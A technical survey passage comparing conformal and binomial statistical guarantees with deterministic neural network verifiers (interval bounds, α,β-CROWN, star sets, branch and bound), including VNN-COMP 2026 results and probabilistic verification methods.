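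Since the network can be wrong, Lin and Bansal draw random states from a set it classifies as safe and simulate the controller from each. They count the collisions and apply the binomial bound described earlier. They give no deterministic proof, so the result depends on the simulator. The choice of starting state is the only source of randomness, and they leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

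The main example has three cars that move at constant speed and must stay more than 0.25 units apart. Each car has a position and a heading, so the system has nine dimensions. The experiment used β = 10⁻¹⁶ and simulated up to about 3.7 million starting states. The largest set without any collisions in simulation had a volume of 0.56, and at least 99.999% of it was safe. Allowing some collisions increased the volume to 0.81, with 99.974% safe. The binomial formula gives the 99.974% figure for 731 collisions in 3,684,118 runs.

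Comparing many candidate sets and keeping the best normally weakens such a guarantee. Here β is so small that, even after a million candidates, the union bound on the chance of any error is only 10⁻¹⁰.

The network often misjudges states from which its own controller does well. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain it on the simulated outcomes, so that its values describe what the controller actually achieves. They then look for a set that is at least 99.99% safe:

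| Problem | Safe volume before | Safe volume after |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last problem, the original network gave no usable safe set at this level, although its controller could land the rocket safely from many states. Retraining helps because it changes which states count as safe without changing the simulated controller.

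Because the distribution is constructed, these percentages are not success rates in operation. A car that often passes through the unsafe 0.01% of states could have a collision rate well above 0.01%.

### Calibrating predicted reachable sets

When the dynamics are unknown, a deterministic method can compute reachable sets from recorded data, but it has to allow for every system that fits the data. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear system with five hidden state variables and two noisy outputs. For one choice of sensors, the deterministic set had an average width of 3.30 at the first predicted step and 6.26 two steps later. A method that used the true system model gave widths of about 0.45.

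They trained a transformer to predict the next reachable set from the previous five. The predicted sets are not guaranteed to contain the true outputs, so the score is the smallest amount by which a predicted set must expand in every direction to include the true output. With 200 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the expanded sets had widths of 0.68 and 0.73 at the same two steps.

The thresholds in this experiment apply to each step separately, so the union bound guarantees only 75% coverage over all five steps. Zhang and colleagues also prove a trajectory-level version that uses each run's largest score. For safety, they still rely on the wide deterministic sets and treat the calibrated ones as tighter predictions with stated coverage.

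The expanded sets contained 100% of the test outputs, above the 95% target. One likely reason is that outputs already inside the predicted set all score zero, and such ties can raise the coverage, as in the earlier ReLU example.

As published, the algorithm also calibrates a slightly different predictor from the one it uses. The transformer receives its own earlier predictions as input during calibration, but expanded versions of them in use. After the first step, the calibrated scores therefore no longer describe the sets it predicts. Feeding back the original predictions and expanding only the reported sets would avoid this.

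### When the controller changes the inputs

Every method here that calibrates on runs of a complete system has the same main weakness. A bound from one closed loop may fail in another because a different controller changes the input distribution.

Suppose the perception error in some region exceeds its bound on one frame in 1,000, independently of the other frames. If a controller crosses the region in five frames, the error exceeds the bound at least once in 0.5% of runs. If a slower controller spends 50 frames there, this rises to 4.9%. State-dependent bounds can therefore fail when the controller changes, but they should still transfer better than time-based ones, because a time-based bound for step 40 describes the error wherever the old controller was at that step.

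Waite and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that all calibration runs use the controller they want to verify, so the runs include the effect of each error on later images. Geng and colleagues keep this requirement in the follow-up. Anyone who changes the controller after a failed proof must therefore collect new runs and repeat the reachability analysis. Waite and colleagues leave two extensions to future work: calibrating with a different, exploratory controller, and transferring a guarantee from a simulator or laboratory to the deployed system.

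In their Mountain Car experiment, they trained the perception network on images with varying contrast, then blurred the images in both the calibration and test runs. The results show that calibration can handle a network used outside its training conditions, but not that the bound would still hold if a new kind of blur appeared after calibration.

*Bridging Dimensions* acknowledges that its guarantee requires independent samples from a fixed distribution, and suggests relaxing this requirement with conformal methods for time series. It also tests noisy images. With the larger of two noise levels, the trajectory method verified 52.7% of the pendulum's safe cells instead of 79.4%, and every cell it verified was truly safe. The drop suggests that the bounds were recalculated with the noise included. If so, this experiment doesn't test the guarantee under a distribution shift after calibration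 either.

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh address such a shift in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems Under Distribution Shift* (2024). Waite and colleagues describe the approach as learning a surrogate for unknown dynamics and using conformal prediction to obtain high-confidence reachable sets. The surrogate's reachable set covers every permitted starting state, so a shift among those states affects only the bound on the surrogate's error. The general corrections for distribution shift can widen that bound.

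Such corrections need a limit on how much the distribution of whole runs can change, and small changes at each step add up. If a new controller or camera changes the distribution of the noise at each step by a total variation of 0.01, the total variation over 90 independent steps can reach 0.6. At δ = 0.05, no finite threshold can correct for a shift of that size, so the analyst has to recalibrate in the new loop.

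## Comparison with interval bounds, reachability and branch and bound

A conformal test uses only a network's outputs, whereas deterministic verifiers use its weights to compute a range that contains every output the network can produce on the input set X. This range may be wider than the true one, so a verifier can leave a true property undecided.

A network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, is enough to see where each method loses precision:

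s = x₁ + x₂, f(x) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

The output is 0 when s is negative, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 1 when s is greater than 1. The true range is [0, 1], so the property f(x) ≤ 1.5 holds.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every unit, one layer at a time. For a linear layer y = Wx + b, the limits are

l_y = W⁺l_x + W⁻u_x + b, u_y = W⁺u_x + W⁻l_x + b,

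where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU replaces any negative limit with 0.

In the example, s lies in [−2, 2], so ReLU(s) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(s − 1) in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives [−1, 2], which does not prove f(x) ≤ 1.5. An output of 2 would require s = 2 in the first ReLU and s ≤ 1 in the second, which interval bounds allow because they treat the two units as independent.

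The same thing happens without any ReLU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds them. With both inputs in [−1, 1], the result, 2x₁, lies in [−2, 2], but interval propagation returns [−4, 4]. The error grows exponentially with depth. Applying the first layer ten times in a row gives intervals that are 32 times too wide.

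Interval propagation is exact for a single linear layer. For the sum of 784 inputs, it returns the range from −784 to 784 in one pass, while the conformal bound was about 60.

### Linear bounds

The CROWN method keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. It bounds the output from above and below by linear functions of x, whose extremes over a box are easy to compute. To do this, it has to replace each ReLU with straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

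αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α between 0 and 1.

A unit is called unstable if its input can change sign. Other units are already linear and need no approximation. CROWN bounds each unstable unit between an upper and a lower line, then substitutes these lines backwards from the output, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where a unit has a positive coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is negative.

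In the example, the upper line for ReLU(s) is s/2 + 1 and the lower line for ReLU(s − 1) is α(s − 1), so

f(x) ≤ s/2 + 1 − α(s − 1).

The maximum of the right-hand side over the square is 2 for α = 0, 3 for α = 1, and 1.5 for α = ½, where the two terms in s cancel. Plain CROWN chooses α by a rule of thumb, which would usually give 0 here and do no better than intervals. α-CROWN starts from that choice and improves α by gradient steps (LeCates and Wu, 2026, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*). It can reach 1.5, which is just enough to prove the property.

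The remaining error comes from the gap between the lines. At z = 0 the upper line is −ul/(u − l) above the ReLU. This gap is 1 for the interval [−2, 2] and 0.1 for [−0.2, 0.2], which is why, as Everett notes, such approximations get looser as the input set grows. The lines also depend on l and u, so the verifier must bound the inputs of every unstable unit before bounding the output. The most precise way to compute these input bounds is to run a separate backward pass for each layer.

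### Star sets

A star set describes a region as a centre plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. A linear layer transforms the centre and the directions, and this introduces no error. At an unstable ReLU, whose input z can be positive or negative within the star, the exact method splits the star in two. It leaves the part with z ≥ 0 unchanged and sets the unit to 0 on the other part.

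The example produces three stars. Where s ≤ 0, the output is 0. Where s is between 0 and 1, the output covers [0, 1]. Where s ≥ 1, the output is 1. A linear program shows that a fourth star, which would require both s ≤ 0 and s ≥ 1, is empty. The union of the other three is exactly the true range.

The number of stars can double at every unstable unit. The approximate version avoids this by keeping a single star. It adds a variable for the unit's output, which must be at least 0, at least z, and no higher than CROWN's upper line. For the example, this gives [−0.5, 1.5], the same range as α-CROWN.

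### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into smaller ones, bounds each, and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose. Smaller regions have tighter bounds, so even interval propagation can prove the property this way.

If the square is split at x₁ = 0, s is at most 1 in the left half, so the second ReLU is always 0 there and the computed range is [0, 1]. In the right half, the computed range is still [−1, 2]. Repeatedly halving the longest side of every undecided box gives, after seven splits in total, eight boxes with upper limits of at most 1.5. With α-CROWN bounds, the first split is enough, because the upper limits of the two halves are 1 and 4/3.

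α,β-CROWN, the best-known verifier of this type, can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how it chooses which input to split. If the linear bound has coefficient aᵢ for input i, it picks the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), because that input contributes most to the width of the bound.

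Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on the sign of an unstable unit instead. In the example, splitting on the sign of s − 1 gives one half in which s ≤ 1 and the second ReLU is 0, so f(x) ≤ s/2 + 1. Over the whole square, this bound still reaches 2, at s = 2, which is outside that half. To correct for this, the verifier adds β(1 − s) to the bound, with β ≥ 0, which is the β in the tool's name. The added term is never negative where s ≤ 1, so the bound remains valid there, and β = ½ lowers its maximum over the square to 1.5. Recomputing the line for ReLU(s) with the new limits on s lowers the maximum further, to 1. In the other half, both units are active and the output is exactly 1.

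The term β(1 − s) replaces a linear program that the verifier would otherwise solve for each branch. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this lets a GPU evaluate thousands of branches together as matrix multiplications.

In a typical run, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample with a gradient attack. If that fails, it computes bounds once for the whole input set before it starts to branch. Li and colleagues add that it keeps searching for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes that branching produces. If it reaches the time limit, it returns an inconclusive result, so in practice even a complete verifier leaves some properties undecided.

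### A violation that sampling misses

The conformal test gives a tighter bound on f than intervals or linear bounds. A uniform random input has a 12.5% probability of giving s ≥ 1, and therefore an output of 1. With K = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the threshold is the 966th smallest output, which is practically always 1, the true maximum.

Now add a narrow spike in one corner of the square:

f⁺(x) = f(x) + 100 · ReLU(s − 1.98).

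At x = (1, 1) the output is 3, so the property f⁺(x) ≤ 1.5 is false. But the output exceeds 1.5 only in the triangle where s > 1.985, which contains about 2.8 of every 100,000 uniform inputs. A batch of 1,000 samples misses this triangle about 97% of the time, and the conformal threshold is again 1.

| Method | Range for f | f ≤ 1.5 | Range for f⁺ | f⁺ ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1 to 2 | undecided | −1 to 4 | undecided |
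| α-CROWN or one approximate star | −0.5 to 1.5 | true | −0.5 to 3 | undecided |
| Exact star sets | 0 to 1 | true | 0 to 3 | false |
| Branch and bound | not needed | true | not needed | false |
| Conformal test, 1,000 samples | at most 1, for 95% of inputs | pass | at most 1, for 95% of inputs | pass |

The conformal result for f⁺ is correct, because far more than 95% of inputs satisfy the property. If the analyst instead sets δ = 0.00001, the test needs at least 460,500 samples. About 13 of them would land in the triangle, and the network would not pass. So a conformal test can detect a spike, but only if the analyst sets the allowed failure rate below the spike's probability.

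A gradient attack also has trouble with this network, because the output is flat between s = 1 and s = 1.98 and the gradient there is zero. An attack that starts below s = 1 climbs to this plateau and stops, unless its steps are large enough to jump across it.

Exact star sets find the violation directly. The star for s ≥ 1.98 has a maximum output of 3, and the linear program that computes it also returns the input that attains it, (1, 1). Branch and bound finds a violation by eliminating boxes on which interval propagation proves the property. After the same seven splits as before, it has eliminated seven boxes, and only the square [0.75, 1]² remains. Further splits narrow the search to the corner, and after eight halvings of each side, the midpoint of the corner box has an output of about 2.2.

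### Side by side

| | Interval and linear bounds | Exact stars, branch and bound | Conformal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim on success | every input in X has the property | every input in X has the property | a random input from D has it with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Access | weights and architecture | weights and architecture | outputs on sampled inputs |
| Assumptions | correct tool and arithmetic | correct tool and arithmetic | independent draws from D, and the same D in use |
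| Direction of error | range too wide, so true properties can stay undecided | none, given enough time | bound can be far below the true maximum |
| Twice the width | about 4 times the work for intervals, up to 8 for linear bounds | possibly exponential | about 4 times the work |
| Twice the depth | 2 times for intervals, up to 4 for linear bounds, and looser ranges | possibly exponential | 2 times the work |
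| More inputs | looser ranges | exponential if the tool splits inputs | larger first layer only |
| Counterexamples | none | one for any false property, given enough time | any that turn up in the batch |
| Rounding errors | usually ignored | usually ignored | included, if calibration runs the deployed program |

The compute figures apply to a network with L fully connected layers of h units each. A forward pass takes about Lh² multiplications, and interval propagation takes a small multiple of that. To bound a whole layer, CROWN multiplies h × h matrices back through every earlier layer, and each product takes h³ multiplications. Bounding all L layers takes on the order of L²h³ multiplications if every unit is unstable. Stable units reduce this number considerably.

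Sampled outputs always lie inside the true range, and computed ranges always contain it, so together they bound the maximum from both sides. For f⁺, a typical batch of samples shows that the maximum is at least 1, and α-CROWN shows that it is at most 3. When the two numbers are close, the analyst knows the maximum almost exactly, without a complete verifier. When they are far apart, either could be far from the true maximum. The samples for f⁺ miss the largest outputs, whereas the interval bound of 2 for f is too loose.

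Someone who can only query a network over the internet cannot run a deterministic verifier but can still run a conformal test. A verifier also requires a rule for each operation in the network and an input set with a suitable shape. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, so users have to rewrite conditions on other regions as implications over a surrounding box. A conformal test works with any region that the analyst can sample.

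Most verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the verifiers compute their bounds in floating point, so rounding errors can invalidate the proofs. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that their tool Luna is sound only up to rounding errors, and add that leading verifiers share this limitation. A verifier could therefore give the wrong verdict on a property that holds by a margin of 10⁻⁹. A conformal test measures the outputs of the actual program, including its rounding errors, but its guarantee covers only the hardware and software that produced the calibration scores.

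### Deterministic tools in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The regular track has 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

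| Place | Tool | Main technique | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | several bounding methods, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | logical clause learning, linear bounds | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
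| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes, splitting | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | star sets, zonotopes, boxes | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | gradient attack, linear bounds | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | branch and bound | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
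| 12 | SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | gradient attack, intervals, input splitting | 0 | 254 | 955 |

A zonotope is a star set whose weights range freely between −1 and 1, so it takes less computation but is less precise. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score and gave no wrong answers.

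α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. A third of them come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, which it solved completely. On the rest, its share was 91%. It solved every problem in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and the others varied widely:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proven | Refuted | No answer | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
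| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| cGAN, image generation | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 | 95% |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | 89% |
| CORA, image classification with short time limits | 0.6–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 80% |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80% |
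| Challenging Certified Training | not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 | 63% |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 62% |

The ACAS Xu networks are the aircraft networks from the *Reluplex* paper. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, yet the transformers, which have about a two-thousandth as many parameters, are harder to verify. The property being verified matters at least as much, and the properties for VGGNet16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on the segmentation networks described earlier, although they are much smaller than VGGNet16, probably in part because they have at least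 92,416 outputs to bound, compared with 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier.

These shares do not predict how often a verifier will succeed on a new network. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks exclude problems that simple linear bounds could already prove. Challenging Certified Training took 18 of its 60 problems from cases where α,β-CROWN had failed to finish in 1,000 seconds. Before that selection, α,β-CROWN had timed out on 5% of 60,000 problems, and on 14% for the hardest of the six networks. These networks were trained to be easier to certify, so timeouts could be more common on an ordinary network. The teams also chose the settings for their own tools, which an ordinary user may find hard to match.

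SuperSimple shows roughly what simple methods achieve. It runs a gradient attack and computes linear bounds, with no branching and no GPU. It solved 46% of the problems, but mostly by finding counterexamples. It returned 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 from α,β-CROWN.

#### Wrong answers and hidden counterexamples

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so it does not show how many false properties a tool claimed to have proven. For example, most of the 955 wrong answers counted against Agate came from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Still, a tool's program can be faulty even if its method is sound. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output a proof that others can check.

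One benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests this with counterexamples that, like the spike in f⁺, are hidden where gradient attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck for 39. SuperSimple, whose only search is a gradient attack, found none. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was on this benchmark.

Errors are harder to detect on ViT because the benchmark's designers removed nearly every problem for which they could find a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, and a program that always answered "proven" could have scored 100%. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while no other tool proved more than 123. Because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, its ViT result needs an independent check.

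The organisers also tightened the rules on rounding. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

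#### Did any verdicts come from conformal prediction?

NNV and its Python successor, n2v, both include a conformal method. NNV's developers say they tailored their approach to each benchmark, usually searching for counterexamples first and then moving from approximate to exact star sets. They list conformal prediction as an additional option and as the only part of NNV that uses a GPU. Ladner and colleagues do not say whether either tool used a conformal method to reach any of its submitted verdicts.

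The scoring has no category for probabilistic answers. A conformal pass could enter the results only as a claim that the property holds, and would earn the same 10 points as a proof. Neither tool gave a wrong answer, but this does not show that their answers were proofs, because a conformal pass is also correct whenever the property is true.

SobolBox submitted verdicts based on sampling. It samples the network, searches for the largest and smallest outputs with an optimiser, and reports that a property holds if no output between them would violate it. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", and unlike a conformal test, SobolBox gives no probability for them. It reported 204 properties as true, and the organisers counted two of its answers as wrong, both on the image generators of the cGAN benchmark.

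### Using more than one GPU

Memory limits the use of linear bounds on large networks. A GPU has to hold both the network's weights and the matrices that CROWN propagates backwards. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, the weights alone take about 4 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to split this memory load between two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a part of every matrix. On a network with one layer divided this way, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. But each GPU lacks the information to compute precise bounds for units inside the divided layers, so the program uses interval propagation there instead. On small networks, the final bounds barely changed with one pair of divided layers, but they loosened by about 2.5 to 5.6 with two pairs and by more than 700 with three. They remained valid, but such loose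 bounds can rarely prove a property.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. The GPUs assemble each layer's full weight matrix when they need it, then discard it. The calculation is the same as on a single GPU, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. The technique reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. It also worked with branch and bound, and completed a proof for a CIFAR-100 network from the 2024 competition.

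Neither technique removes the main obstacle to complete verification. During branch and bound, the slopes α that the verifier stores for each unstable unit take up more memory than the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes instead. They tested only two GPUs, so it is unclear how the savings would grow with more.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on who picks the inputs and how rare a failure has to be.

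1. Run a gradient attack first, whatever the property. If it finds a violation, the only remaining question is how often violations occur under D, which a conformal or binomial test can answer.
2. If an opponent can choose the inputs, or a single failure is unacceptable, use a deterministic verifier. Start with linear bounds, which take seconds on many networks, and move to branch and bound if they are inconclusive.
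3. If the verifier proves the property, a conformal test of the same property adds little. A property that holds on all of X has probability 1 under every distribution on X. It can still be worth running the deployed program on a few thousand samples to catch rounding errors and conversion mistakes.
4. If inputs arise at random and some failures are tolerable, a conformal test may be enough. But δ = 10⁻⁹ at β = 0.01 would take 4.6 billion forward passes. For rates that low, a deterministic verifier is worth trying even when nobody is attacking the network.
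5. If the verifier cannot handle the network or runs out of time, report the universal property as undecided and give the conformal result beside it.

An analyst can also combine the methods on a single property. Everett describes a partitioning scheme in which the verifier stops splitting a box once the output range computed for that box lies inside the range of outputs already found by random sampling, because a tighter range for the box could not shrink the overall range. This saves computing time without weakening the proof.

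The reverse combination uses a partial proof to direct the sampling. When branch and bound runs out of time, it has often proven the property on part of X, and only the rest can contain violations. If the unproven part has probability q under D, and at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from that part violate the property, the overall violation rate is at most qε.

For f⁺, interval propagation left only the square [0.75, 1]² unproven after seven splits, so q = 1/64 under uniform sampling. Drawing 1,000 samples from this square instead of the whole input set raises the chance of hitting the spike from 3% to about 83%. If all 1,000 samples satisfy the property, the binomial bound limits the violation rate inside the square to 0.46% with 99% confidence. The limit over the whole input set is 0.0072%, which is 64 times lower than the same number of samples could establish without the partial proof.

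This requires knowing q, the probability D gives the unproven part, and being able to sample from that part. Both are easy for a uniform distribution over a few boxes but harder for recorded camera images, where the analyst would have to estimate q from data and keep only the recordings that fall in the unproven part. If the network has hundreds of inputs, the verifier may also prove the property on so little of X that q stays close to 1 and the combination gains almost nothing.

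## Other methods that give a probability instead of a proof

Some verifiers use the network's weights to compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a property holds. Others follow a standard verification algorithm but replace its hardest step with sampling. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every input in a ball, but only for a version of the network that averages its answers over random noise.

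### Guaranteed bounds from the weights

If D has a known formula, a verifier can split the input set into boxes and add up their probabilities. Suppose it proves that the property holds for every input in boxes with total probability L, and fails for every input in boxes with total probability V. The probability that the property holds for a random input from D then lies between L and 1 − V.

For example, after seven splits, interval propagation had proven that the spiked network f⁺ from the previous section satisfies f⁺(x) ≤ 1.5 everywhere except on one box, which has probability 1/64 under uniform sampling. The property therefore holds with probability at least 63/64, or 98.4%. This result has no sampling error and no confidence level, because it doesn't depend on a random batch.

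*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) applies this kind of input splitting on a large scale. Its method can also check conditions that combine several probabilities, by narrowing the range for each probability until the ranges determine whether the condition holds.

#### Probabilistic hulls

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the boxes, which they call hulls, more carefully. They assume Gaussian inputs. After a change of coordinates the inputs are independent, so the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities that any statistics library can compute. The algorithm repeats four steps:

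1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on random points in the box. If some have the property and others violate it, keep mainly the points whose outputs are close to the limit.
3. Fit a regression tree to the points. The tree cuts the box along one input at a time, and its leaves are smaller boxes that tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.
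4. Use CROWN's linear bounds to label each new box safe, unsafe or undecided.

The samples only determine where to cut, so an unlucky batch slows the method down but cannot make the result wrong. The sampling can treat the network as a black box, but CROWN needs the weights, so Li and colleagues' statement that they need only a black box applies just to the sampling.

They tested one property on nine of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs. The gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, and each run took between 47 and 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool that attaches probabilities to star sets, had gaps of 4.6 to 12.0 points. Basic input splitting did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. But ProbStar's upper bounds were never worse, and since both intervals are valid, an analyst could use the tighter lower bound and the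 tighter upper bound.

At δ = 0.05, the new lower bounds prove the property for four of the nine networks and leave five undecided. Testing 100,000 random inputs would estimate each probability to within about half a percentage point, with 99% confidence. A guaranteed bound would be most useful for very rare failures, which take too many samples to measure. But these runs stopped refining a box once its probability fell to 10⁻⁵, and thousands of such boxes together leave the bounds far too loose for such rare failures.

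On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gaps ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. For images, the number of boxes becomes unmanageable.

#### Splitting on ReLU units

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) avoids this growth by splitting on the signs of ReLU inputs instead. For example, suppose the function is the earlier one without the spike, f(x) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) with s = x₁ + x₂, both inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and the property is f(x) ≤ 0.5.

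Before any split, the linear bounds are too loose to say much. One valid upper bound is f(x) ≤ s/2 + 1, which proves the property only where s ≤ −1, so the probability is at least 12.5%. Splitting on the signs of s and s − 1 makes the network linear in each branch:

- Where s < 0, the output is 0 and the property holds. This branch contributes 50%.
- Where 0 ≤ s < 1, the output is s, so the property holds for s ≤ 0.5. This contributes 21.9%.
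- Where s ≥ 1, the output is 1 and the property fails.

The total, 71.9%, is exact. In a deeper network, the input of a later unit is not linear in x, so BaB-prob puts linear bounds on it too. For the lower probability bound, it counts only inputs for which the linear bounds guarantee both the signs in the branch and the property. For the upper bound, it counts every input that the linear bounds cannot rule out. At each step, it splits the branch with the largest gap between its two probability bounds. A network has finitely many ReLU units, so the two bounds eventually meet, though this may take exponentially many branches.

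Wang and Tsiotras tested BaB-prob with small Gaussian noise, a required probability of 95% and a limit of 120 seconds per problem. The table shows the share of problems each method decided on five benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025. PROVEN, a method from 2019, computes linear bounds once and never splits units. BaB-prob has two rules for choosing which unit to split, and the table shows the better of the two results.

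| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP, sentence classification | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| CORA, image classification | 784–3,072 | 19% | 17% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Input splitting is better on these two benchmarks, which have very few inputs, and BaB-prob is better on the rest. The semidefinite method from 2019 ran out of memory or time in the main experiments. Even BaB-prob has trouble with fairly small networks. It decided only a third of the problems on the deepest and widest convolutional network for CIFAR-10, which has four hidden layers of 32 channels.

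BaB-prob has no sampling error in theory, but the published runs have some. Each branch requires the probability that a Gaussian input satisfies several linear inequalities at once, which is slow to compute exactly in high dimension. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate these probabilities by Monte Carlo sampling, and report a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. An analyst who accepts that confidence could sample the network directly. If 180 random inputs all satisfy the property, a binomial test shows with 99.99% confidence that the property holds with probability at least 95%. This takes 180 forward passes, however many branches BaB-prob would need. Wang and Tsiotras also used direct sampling to get the reference answers when they checked BaB-prob's correctness on small networks.

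#### Partly known input distributions

The methods above need an exact formula for D, which is available for few real sensors. A probability box instead requires only a lower and an upper limit on the distribution function of each input. For example, if a sensor's error is normal with mean 0 and an unknown standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.2, the chance of an error above 2 is between 0.6% and 4.8%. Propagating such limits through a network gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation, and these bounds hold for every distribution within the box.

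Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, describe an earlier method that uses sets to bound the probability that a property holds. Its bounds are guaranteed but conservative. Their alternative covers the input boxes with sample points and runs those points through the network. They prove error bounds that depend on how densely the points cover the boxes rather than on chance in the sampling. On ACAS Xu, they used their method to verify properties and to measure how loose the set-based bounds were.

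The dependence between inputs matters as much as their individual distributions. In the sum of 784 inputs, the bound was far higher when the inputs could always equal one another, and a method that uses only the individual distributions has to allow for this case. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) therefore also propagates limits on the dependence. It represents an output as a collection of intervals, each with a probability. If intervals with total probability 0.6 lie inside the safe range and others with total probability 0.3 cross its edge, the property holds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The paper leaves an implementation and tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

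### Sampling inside a verifier

#### Sampled ranges for hidden units

In deep networks, the ranges that CROWN computes for the inputs of hidden units are often much too wide, which loosens every later bound. PT-LiRPA, the method of *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimates these ranges by running the network on random inputs and recording the smallest and largest value that each unit receives. It then computes linear bounds from the estimated ranges in the usual way.

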